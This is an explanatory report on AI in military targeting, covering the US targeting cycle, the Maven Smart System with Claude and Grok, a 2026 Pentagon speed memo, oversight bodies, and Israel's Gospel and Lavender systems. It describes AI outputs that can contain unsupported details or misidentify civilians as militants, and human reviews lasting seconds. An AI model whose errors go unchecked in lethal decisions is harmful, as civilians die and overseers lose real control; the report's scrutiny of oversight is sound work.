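# Government use of AI in military targeting and the demands for oversight

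## How air targets are chosen, where AI enters, and who is supposed to check

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, in what order and by what means. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. AI's share grew after 2017, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began Project Maven, a programme to apply image recognition to surveillance data. Today's systems pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite pictures, combine records from different agencies and suggest which targets to strike first. The United States used such systems in its 2026 war with Iran, and Israel has used its own in Gaza.

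Both armed forces say the systems assist the people who decide whether to strike. Legislators, auditors and human rights groups want to know how often the systems are wrong, and whether the people who receive their output have the time and the means to notice. Those questions make sense only with some knowledge of the ordinary procedure for choosing a target, most of which is older than the AI.

### Three legal duties

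The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds attackers whatever tools they use. Three of its duties govern the choice of targets.

- Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives: a pilot may bomb a missile store but not the clinic down the road.
- Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage: flattening a full apartment block to destroy two old rockets in the basement would fail.
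- Feasible precautions are the practical steps that an attacker must take to verify a target and spare civilians: bombing the store at night, when the workshop next door is empty, is one.

A building counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, gives the example of a school, which may become a lawful target if enemy troops take up position inside and may stop being one if they leave. The school can look the same from above whether or not troops are inside. Software that recognises buildings can therefore supply evidence about a target's legal status, but appearance alone will not settle it.

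### One target, from guidance to damage report

In a hypothetical US operation, analysts suspect that three long sheds on the edge of a provincial town hold ballistic missiles. A clinic stands 200 metres to the east. The sheds would go through the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases that staff may overlap or repeat. Officers were still learning the same six phases in August 2026, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026).

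The joint force commander first sets objectives, such as stopping missile attacks on shipping, and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, how analysts must identify them, and who may approve what. Software can search existing databases for sites that fit an objective, but the commander still sets the objective and decides how much risk to civilians it might justify.

AI has the most uses in the next stage, target development. Analysts study the whole missile force before turning to the sheds, including launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links, weather radars and the roads between them. They assess how much each part matters, how soon its loss would affect the enemy and how quickly the enemy could repair it. They then open an electronic target folder for the sheds to hold the imagery, coordinates, intelligence and legal notes. An image-recognition model could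 search months of satellite pictures for launch vehicles nearby. Other software could merge those detections with an intercepted call and an old database entry for the same site, rank the sheds against several hundred other places, and draft the folder's text. Errors can enter at each point. A long vehicle detected as a launcher may be a grain lorry, the merged records may describe two different places, and a language model may add a detail that no source supports. An analyst has to decide whether the evidence supports the label "missile store".

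*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of the technology, treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses with their own difficulties. This distinction is sensible because a ranking of targets is harder to check than a detection. When a detector marks a vehicle as a launcher, the analyst can look at the picture and disagree, but a ranking combines facts, priorities and guesses about consequences, so no single picture can show that it is wrong.

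Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by giving an opinion on whether the folder describes it correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve this optional step for targets that the commander thinks are easy to mistake or that may also serve civilians, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander can go ahead even if the agencies express doubts. A board also validates candidate targets by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fight). Software might warn the board that the newest picture in the folder is fourteen months old, but the board has to judge whether that is too old.

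A clinic should be on the no-strike list, the register of hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other places that forces may not attack without special authority. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System US staff use to prepare and manage strikes, makes a tool for consulting the list. According to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the user picks a radius around the target and a set of data sources, which always include the no-strike list, and the program searches the circle for schools, hospitals or housing. Palantir sees room to add fresher sources, such as phone locations and recent photographs from aid groups, because the list can be out of date. The search will miss a clinic that nobody has recorded or one just outside the chosen radius.

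The data behind these checks may also come from one place. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in 2018 a single national database held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders, and copied its contents to hundreds of nodes around the world. This keeps staff from working with conflicting versions, but it also spreads a wrong entry to everyone, so a check by software and a check by a person may agree only because both relied on the same mistake.

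Specialists then choose a weapon. They have long used computer models to predict the damage, entering the size, shape and hardness of the sheds and the height and angle from which a bomb would arrive. AI could propose a weapon for every target on a list at once. Trained and certified staff estimate how much each option would harm civilians. For example, a smaller bomb might spare the clinic but leave one shed standing. The decision to strike must not rest on a number alone, and if the expected harm exceeds the limits for that theatre of war, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

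Estimators cannot learn from a register of buildings who is inside or nearby at a given hour. Palantir has demonstrated software that detects civilians around a proposed target, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a user can confirm or reject its findings before adding them to the check. The demonstration, held at a trade show, does not establish whether the detections are good enough to rely on.

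A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate, must be on hand during planning and execution to advise the commander, who makes the decisions. A language model could find the relevant rule of engagement or summarise a long folder for either of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, addresses the limits of such help in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), a post on its law blog. The ICRC says a system's output may inform a decision that the law assigns to people, such as whether a person or object is a lawful target, but must not replace their judgement.

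Staff now rank the sheds against other targets that need aircraft and munitions. The list may be longer than the force can strike in the time available, and the commander approves, rejects or amends it. Planning software can help assign aircraft and schedule the strikes. How much time AI saves depends on what causes the delay. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria, because for some targets their orders required them to be certain there would be no collateral damage. Better analysis might satisfy such a rule sooner, but only a commander or a government can relax it.

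On the day of the strike, aircrew and operations staff check again that they have the right sheds and that the target is still valid, because the site may have changed since the folder was compiled. If the missiles have gone and a furniture maker has moved in, they must cancel the strike. AI can help to watch the site and flag changes. In June 2025, a US Air Force squadron in Nevada tested a tool that gave real-time recommendations to teams dealing with fast-moving targets.

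After the strike, analysts assess the damage. Software can compare before-and-after images, and people judge what the bomb did to the sheds, whether it performed as the models predicted, what else it hit and whether to attack again.

The sheds are a planned target, which staff may have months to study. A launcher that drives out of one is harder to target. Officers compress the same steps for such fleeting targets, usually into the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete the sequence with much less outside coordination and approval.

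Figures for the pace of a campaign combine the two kinds of target. The Washington Post reported that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and the Georgia Tech article *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats the figure. That averages one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone examined each target, because planners could have built many of the target folders, well or badly, long before the war.

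### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the story of the sheds, a person decides at every step. Software that sorts information and suggests targets or actions, but leaves the decisions to a person, is a decision-support system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Georgia Tech article, by a scholar of strategic technology and former naval intelligence officer, classifies Maven as a decision-support system. It does the same for the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, and for Claude, the Anthropic language model that US planners have used inside Maven. Autonomy in weapons is not new, since air-defence systems such as Patriot have long had fully automatic modes.

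The two kinds of system can share components. A model that marks a launcher on an analyst's screen could also guide a drone into it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, therefore compares more than their technology. It also considers how they affect the decision to use force, how much of the targeting cycle they cover, and what part they play in carrying out a decision.

Most existing rules address autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over machines that might kill without a human decision, and the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, concerns autonomy in weapon systems. Decision-support systems largely fell outside that debate because they fire nothing themselves and a person decides whether to act on their output, so governments could treat them like ordinary office software. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled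 Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, observe that these systems have drawn comparatively little attention in a discussion centred on autonomous weapons. The three legal duties apply to attacks involving either kind of system, but decision support has mostly lacked binding rules of its own on matters such as testing, record-keeping and the time a reviewer needs.

The case for treating targeting software so differently from autonomous weapons rests on the person who reviews the software's output. But people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The Just Security article *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether operators exercise meaningful control if they approve a final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. An analyst with thirty seconds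 and only a score to look at, for example, would have the authority to reject a target but nothing to base a rejection on. She could still ask for the pictures or refuse to sign, so the software would not be an autonomous weapon, but the phrase "a human decides" can describe very different amounts of checking.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff described a mild form of the problem in 2018. They classed targeting automation as "decision support technology" and encouraged commanders to use it where possible, but warned staff against depending on it for expertise they should have themselves. Their example was weather data that passes from machine to machine until it reaches a user who does not know its weaknesses or whether a forecaster ever looked at it. The Joint Targeting School's 2026 syllabus lists lessons on the law of war, weapons, cyberspace and space, but none of its lesson titles or objectives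 mentions AI. Instructors may cover it under another heading.

### Who is supposed to check

Validation boards, lawyers and damage analysts inside the military look at particular targets. Other overseers mostly examine programmes, budgets and patterns of conduct, usually afterwards.

In Congress, the armed services committees of the House and Senate write the annual defence authorization bill, which sets policy for the military and can require reports from the Pentagon. The intelligence committees oversee the agencies whose imagery and intercepts go into the target folders, and the law requires those agencies to keep them informed. The appropriations committees decide how much money a programme receives and can attach conditions to it. None of these committees approves individual strikes, but all of them can issue subpoenas and hold hearings, including closed ones.

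Inspectors general are independent auditors and investigators inside government departments. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and report findings to Congress. The Secretary of Defense may block an inquiry on certain national security grounds, but must then explain why to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, has a legal right to see agency records, with some exceptions. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

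The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major systems in realistic conditions and reports to the Secretary and Congress on whether they work. The office covers only the programmes under its oversight, which limits its ability to check software that the Pentagon buys and updates in small steps.

The civilian harm staff, who work closest to the strikes, help commanders foresee, investigate and respond to harm to civilians. They advise commanders but have no veto. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, approved a plan in 2022 to build up this work, and the law requires the Pentagon to keep a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Trump administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first. Just Security reports that the administration has significantly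 cut the resources for assessing civilian harm as the number of AI-assisted operations has grown.

Almost every phase of the targeting cycle produces documents that an overseer examining a strike can ask for. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, lists examples in *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, which deals with US attacks on vessels since September 2025. They include the commander's guidance, the intelligence behind each target, the successive target lists and the no-strike list. POGO also asks what the lawyers advised and whether anyone recommended calling off a strike. For a strike that involved AI, an overseer would also need to ask what the system proposed, what data it used, and what the reviewer saw and changed.

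### What outsiders can see

The public seldom gets any of those records, because most of them are secret. The evidence that does come out is of several kinds, and each is good for different things:

- statements that officials make under their own names, which commit the speaker but reveal only what the speaker chooses;
- accounts that insiders give to journalists, which come closer to daily practice and are harder to check;
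- the record of single strikes, above all the one on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, where reporters and investigators have tried to establish the cause;
- field investigations of what bombs hit and whom they killed, which can document harm without access to the software that may have contributed to it;
- tests of accuracy and experiments on human reviewers, which measure error directly, though often outside combat;
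- reports by auditors and test offices, whose authors can see internal records but may have to withhold much of what they find;
- questions from legislators, together with the answers and refusals that they receive.

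## What officials have said under their own names

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has supplied much of the official record on AI in the Iran war. He demonstrated the Maven Smart System at a conference in March 2026, described it to Congress in May, swore a court declaration about it in June and praised it at another conference in September. His office runs the team behind the system, so he has firsthand knowledge of it and a stake in its success. The commanders who used it in the war also know it firsthand and have much the same stake.

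### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow task of searching drone video. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the video for small signs of a threat. Maven's engineers thought image-recognition models could do the searching and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

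The public can learn about the motives of the people involved from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *Rules of engagement*, a review of the book by Cullen (2026), describes its central figure, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor. In Afghanistan in the 2000s, Cukor saw poor intelligence lead to wrongly identified targets and the needless deaths of Americans and civilians. He later sought support for AI as an aid to intelligence rather than targeting, although better intelligence would lead to better targeting. He also set the conditions that people would still make the final decisions about targets and that the laws of war would apply to AI as they do to any other method. Cullen adds that Cukor's team mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and does not seem to have given much attention to reducing civilian casualties.

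Google was an early contractor on Maven. Thousands of its employees protested against the work, and in 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract. According to Cullen, Google's reluctance later faded, and it became one of several large technology companies that developed and tested tools for Maven. Palantir, which did not share that reluctance, took on a growing share of the work and built the platform that staff now call the Maven Smart System.

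The platform addressed a problem that better image recognition could not solve. Stanley told Congress that the original idea was "correct but insufficient", because analysts still had to copy findings into slides and turn between eight unconnected screens. The Maven team sent engineers to work beside military staff and designed the software around how the staff made decisions, which turned a tool for watching video into one for planning strikes.

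In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the armed forces and the intelligence services, took over Maven's image-recognition work. The Pentagon's digital and AI office kept other parts of Maven. An overseer investigating why the software mislabelled a building may therefore need records from both.

The Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for Maven to more than $1 billion in 2025, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. Programmes of record have an established place in the Pentagon's budget and purchasing plans, which should make Maven easier for Congress to follow. Stanley testified that traditional programmes of record were built for scale but not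 for speed, but in the same statement he presented Maven's move to that status as progress.

### How the Maven Smart System works

Stanley demonstrated the system in March at a conference held by Palantir, which sells it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, describes what he showed. The steps are easiest to follow with a single target, such as a missile launcher that drives out of one of the three sheds in the earlier example.

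Maven first collects radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, electronic communications and other data. Stanley told Congress that during the war his teams added new sources of intercepted signals, and that when US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, requested commercial data, they supplied it in under 24 hours. A new feed might supply the one picture that shows the launcher leaving, but adding feeds this quickly gives staff little time to learn their faults before relying on them.

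Image-recognition models then search the pictures and mark objects that resemble a launcher. Maven was originally built to do this, and people outside Stanley's office also say such tools have helped. HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury* quotes the head of Air Force special operations as saying that analysts used AI on drone video and other data in the Iran campaign. He said they could pass findings to the intelligence agencies in seconds, while the normal process might take hours.

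Next, the software puts everything on one map, which officers call a common operating picture. The marked vehicle, a radar track and an intercepted call might all appear at the same road junction. Stanley said the map replaced eight or nine separate systems. An analyst can see at once that three sources agree, but may have to open each one to find that the image is two days old.

A user can now select the launcher as a target. The system identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. The user clicks on one to choose it. According to Klare, after the strike the system can review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

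Language models came later. Klare says Claude was added in late 2024, and Stanley's office, the CDAO, announced in July 2025 that it was offering generative models inside Maven and other platforms. With a language model, commanders can ask the system to list radar stations, missile batteries, communications sites or senior enemy commanders and rank them by strategic importance. An analyst cannot check such a ranking as easily as a single detection.

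In Klare's account, a person clicks at the important moments, but the demonstration includes no target validation, legal advice or search of the no-strike list. Those checks may happen elsewhere in the software or outside it, and a sales event is an unlikely place to show them. The account leaves unclear whether the platform blocks a strike plan until a lawyer and a validation board have signed it, or lets the user skip those approvals.

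### The January 2026 order to move faster

Seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025. "Speed wins," he wrote, and he told senior officers and officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". He did not define the phrase, but AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

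Several of Hegseth's orders relate to targeting. One project is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to permit "any lawful use", a demand central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

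Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum deals with buying and fielding software, so the board seems more likely to waive a test than a rule about strikes. Still, Hegseth named no policies that the board could not waive, and much of the Pentagon's procedure for testing AI and choosing targets rests on its own policies rather than statute.

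Each of the strategy's seven leading projects has one accountable leader, who must show progress to senior officials every month. Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how quickly the projects deploy their tools, how long their operational cycles take, how much people use AI systems and what effect the systems have on missions. Future funding would depend mainly on use and effect. The public text sets no measure for errors or harm to civilians and does not discuss human review. Its passage on "Responsible AI" concerns ideological bias in models and the limits suppliers place on how models are used. The memorandum's classified annexes may contain further requirements.

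Hegseth justified the speed by arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that staff should not have to work with models months or years old. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, and slow analysis can leave a commander relying on outdated information. But a new model can fail in ways that tests of the old one would not reveal. With 30 days from public release to deployment, testers have little time to find out how it handles material such as intercepted Farsi conversations or pictures of Iranian towns.

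### The official account of the Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Fact sheets and statements by military units, collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), put the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets. CENTCOM counted more than 1,700 after 72 hours, according to Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave a total of more than 11,000 by 28 March, and CENTCOM put it above 13,000 on 6 April.

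Officials say the 13,000 strikes took 38 days, though people often say a month. The average over 38 days was about 340 strikes a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that much of the work behind the fast start was done before the war. In IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, he describes the attack as the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets. AI may have helped with that planning too.

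Caine later said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged in real time and had not been planned in advance, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. That averages about 100 a day. Faster software would help most with these strikes, which staff also have the least time to check. Caine credited rapid command-and-control systems and did not single out AI.

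Officials have also broken down the total by type. Klare cites a White House count of more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. According to the Department of War, Caine listed more than 450 ballistic missile stores and 800 attack drone stores. The White House called all 13,000 legitimate military targets, while the New York Times and other outlets reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. The official categories record what US forces believed they were attacking, so a clinic wrongly listed in a database as a command post would be counted as a command post.

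Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, made the main statement about AI on 11 March. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that he credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" with sifting large amounts of data in seconds. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, and on what not to shoot and when. He did not name the tools. In the video, which Dailymotion carries with a transcript, he says his examples "aren't classified". In April he told reporters that he had met teams who used AI every day and that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, other commanders also say that AI assists and humans decide.

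Cooper's assurance is a real commitment, because a single strike that no person approved would break it. He was well placed to know the procedure, but he did not say how long reviewers had, whether they looked at the original pictures, or how many of the system's suggestions they rejected. The rejection rate would be especially useful. A rate of one in five would show that reviewers were doing some checking, while a rate close to zero could mean either that the suggestions were excellent or that reviewers were approving them by habit.

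Cooper said that AI could reduce processes from hours or days to seconds. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut "targeting timelines" from days to seconds, then said a page later that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in CENTCOM's region had fallen from weeks to hours. Both of Stanley's claims can be true if they concern different tasks. A search for every picture of a particular road might well take seconds, but the full procedure cannot if analysts read the folder, a lawyer gives advice and a board validates the target. If officials meant the full procedure, the final human decision that Cooper described would be little more than a formality.

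Officials have mostly described the benefit of saving time in terms of pace and scale. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports Cooper's remark that the campaign was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Saving time need not weaken the checks, since an analyst who receives her pictures an hour sooner could spend that hour looking at them.

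### The Grok declaration

The most detailed official claim about a language model's part in the war came out of a lawsuit about air pollution. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI and MZX Tech, alleging that they were running 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The turbines power data centres for Grok, xAI's language model. In May the NAACP asked the court to stop xAI from running the turbines during the case.

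The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June in support of xAI, asks the court to dismiss the suit. Government lawyers attached a sworn declaration from Stanley to support their argument that the suit threatened national security. Stanley called Grok one of only three advanced commercial models suitable for critical work on both secret and top-secret networks. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that he also warned that xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions if the plant closed.

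Stanley cited the war to show how much the Pentagon depended on Grok, a government version of which runs inside Maven. He wrote that the technology had "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, and he called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible.

Accounts differ on whether Stanley mainly credited Grok or Maven. In the Justice Department's brief, Stanley says that Grok, working through Maven, enabled the strikes. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes the same passage as saying that Maven enabled them and Grok increased efficiency. That version credits Grok with much less, since Maven had its map, data feeds and image recognition before it had any language model.

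The numbers are a reason for caution about either version. C4ISRNET takes the 96 hours to be the first four days of combat. CENTCOM counted 1,700 targets across the whole campaign after three days. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* gave CENTCOM's count as "nearly 2,000" soon afterwards, and it was above 2,000 by 5 March. If C4ISRNET is right, Stanley credited the software with practically every target that US forces struck in the period. He had done something similar in May, when he told Congress that Maven and the data platform had enabled strikes on all 13,000. A count of only the targets Grok helped with would probably have been lower. Stanley's figures look like campaign totals that he attributed to the software because staff used it during the campaign.

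Grok also arrived very late. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on 23 February, five days before the war, and noted that Claude had until then been the only model available on those systems. Grok could therefore have done little to develop targets that planners had studied for months or years. It could still have summarised folders, searched reports or drafted orders once the fighting began. The brief's account of the war does not mention Claude's part in the work or any mistakes by Grok.

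C4ISRNET notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that he identified none of the 2,000 targets. Outsiders cannot judge the risk without knowing what Grok was used for. A clumsy summary of a weather report would do little harm, but a summary that left out the sentence "a school now occupies the east wing" could contribute to a strike on that school.

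Stanley said Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (words and parts of words) a day on the top-secret network, which he compared to as many as six million pages of text. The total shows that people rely on these tools heavily, but it combines very different kinds of work. Stanley listed readiness and recruitment among Grok's uses in Maven, alongside targeting and intelligence.

Lying in a sworn statement is a crime, so it deserves more weight than a conference speech. But Stanley could make a strong general claim with little risk that anyone would challenge its details. The government needed to show that Grok mattered, and it argued that the judge had no power to examine its reasons for ending the case. If the judge agreed, nobody would question Stanley about what "enabled" meant. Lawyers for the NAACP, who had their own case to win, dismissed the security concerns as "vague" and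 accused the government of protecting a wealthy company.

### Users, shortages and error rates

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a conference in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000, Harper reports, and that the Pentagon was extending it to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. Stanley told the same conference that the military's use of AI had produced "magic on the battlefield".

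The user figures are hard to reconcile. In May, Stanley had reported more than 50,000 users and a fourfold increase, without saying when the increase began. If it began in January, the number of users then would have been about 12,500, a quarter of Mazol's figure. The two men may have been counting from different dates, or Stanley may have been referring to only part of the military. Neither man defined "user", so the 100,000 could include a logistics officer who opens the map once a month as well as an analyst who nominates targets every day.

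Officials sometimes admit to problems. Mazol said that the Pentagon was short of secure computing power, and Stanley said that it was not good at connecting its supply data, which it would need to do in a longer war. Both were in a position to know, though Mazol's admission also supported the Pentagon's request that Congress fund new government-owned data centres.

Officials have said far less about accuracy. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI could search large amounts of data faster than an analyst working alone, and "often more accurately", but he gave no error rate and cited no test. He said the question was no longer whether the technology worked but how to extend it to more than three million people. Part of the reason may be that the January strategy required his office to measure speed and use but set no comparable measure for mistakes.

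The Pentagon has good reason to keep some accuracy figures secret. If Iran knew that the models often missed launchers under a certain kind of netting, it would buy more of the netting. Knowing how often reviewers rejected the system's suggestions overall would help an enemy much less, but Stanley did not give Congress that figure in his public testimony.

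## What insiders have told journalists

Stanley gave Congress no error rate for the Maven Smart System, but Israeli intelligence officers have given journalists one for an Israeli system. They said that about one in ten of the people it marked as militants were not militants. The officers spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check what jobs they held, and nobody can question them under oath. But they could describe how their colleagues worked on a busy night, and a military spokesman is unlikely to volunteer that information.

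### The Gospel and its proposed buildings

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, is an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services discussed Israeli targeting in Gaza for *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Some had worked in military intelligence or the air force during operations in Gaza.

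Insiders said the Gospel processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could, and that it recommended sites including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Another source had worked in the army's targets division, which opened in 2019. He said staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced.

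Not all seven could speak about the new war from experience. One, a security official who had worked on earlier operations, prefaced his account of the current rules with "to my understanding".

Much of the story does not depend on insiders' accounts. On 2 November 2023 the Israeli army's spokesman said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an Israeli newspaper that the army once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 operation its new "machine" generated 100 a day.

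The Israel Defense Forces' fullest reply, IDF (2024, updated October 2026), describes a more modest tool. According to the IDF, the Gospel merges data from separate sources and suggests which physical objects an analyst should study. The analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target. The IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools select strike targets autonomously. But the former officer had said that a person did look at each target, and had complained that the look could be brief.

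The two sides therefore agree that the Gospel exists and that it speeds up the work. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the opposing accounts, notes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides disagree about how closely anyone examined those targets.

The pace of the bombing does not settle that dispute. According to the army, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. In 2021 it had attacked 1,500 in 11 days, about 136 a day. The Gospel may have helped keep the target list full. But the sources also said that the army had begun to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had not regularly done before. That change would have added thousands of addresses even without the Gospel.

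### Lavender and its scores for people

Lavender identifies people as potential targets. Six intelligence officers described it in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). All six had served during the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets, so they were better placed as witnesses than the earlier seven.

By their account, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance records on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people with similar characteristics, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, suggests that such characteristics might include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often, though many civilians also change phones and move house during a war.

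Officers chose the score at which a person became a potential target. A man with a score of 70 would not be a potential target on a day when the threshold was 80, but would become one if it dropped to 65. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family home.

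The army replied to the magazine, and separately to the Guardian. Its main answers stand beside the claims here.

| Claim | Who made it to +972 Magazine | Reply from the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four of the six officers | Lavender is a database. Nobody becomes a target merely by being in it. |
| About 10% of them did not belong to an armed group | Several officers, citing an internal check | The tools reduce the risk of errors. The reply gives no rate. |
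| Review of a marked person took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it. |
| In the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers, one for each figure | Procedures require a separate assessment for every strike. |

B. said the 37,000 figure was the peak, and that the number "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. It is not a count of the dead. The army denied to the magazine that any kill list existed. It describes Lavender as a database, which is compatible with part of the officers' account, since a database can hold a score beside each name.

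The IDF also told the Guardian that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is harder to accept, because a senior officer had already described that kind of system. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 Magazine obtained the footage. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and stressed that people made the decisions. The quoted passages do not name Lavender.

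### What the 10 per cent means

The error rate came from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged that 90 per cent were connected to Hamas. The officers said the army then approved wide use of the lists.

Chance alone would make that result only slightly uncertain. If the sample held 300 names, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving an error rate between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent. Among 37,000 people, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrongly marked.

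But that calculation assumes that the staff judged each name correctly and that later names resembled the sample. Both assumptions are doubtful. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers were equally loose, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. And whenever officers lowered the threshold, they added people with weaker evidence against them, whom the original sample would not have covered. B. said that at such times the system flagged civil defence staff and police officers. The true error rate could therefore have been well above 10 per cent, although the checkers may also have wrongly cleared some militants.

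The rate also does not measure what share of the dead were civilians, because officers did not strike everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified man at home could kill his whole family.

### Twenty seconds and twenty civilians

B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, which he could often tell from a voice. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. He did dozens of these checks a day. A separate check of the expected harm to civilians followed before any strike.

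Only B. gave that figure. Other sources supported the broader claim that, for junior militants, the only required check was that the target was male. That check would catch the error if a Hamas member had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

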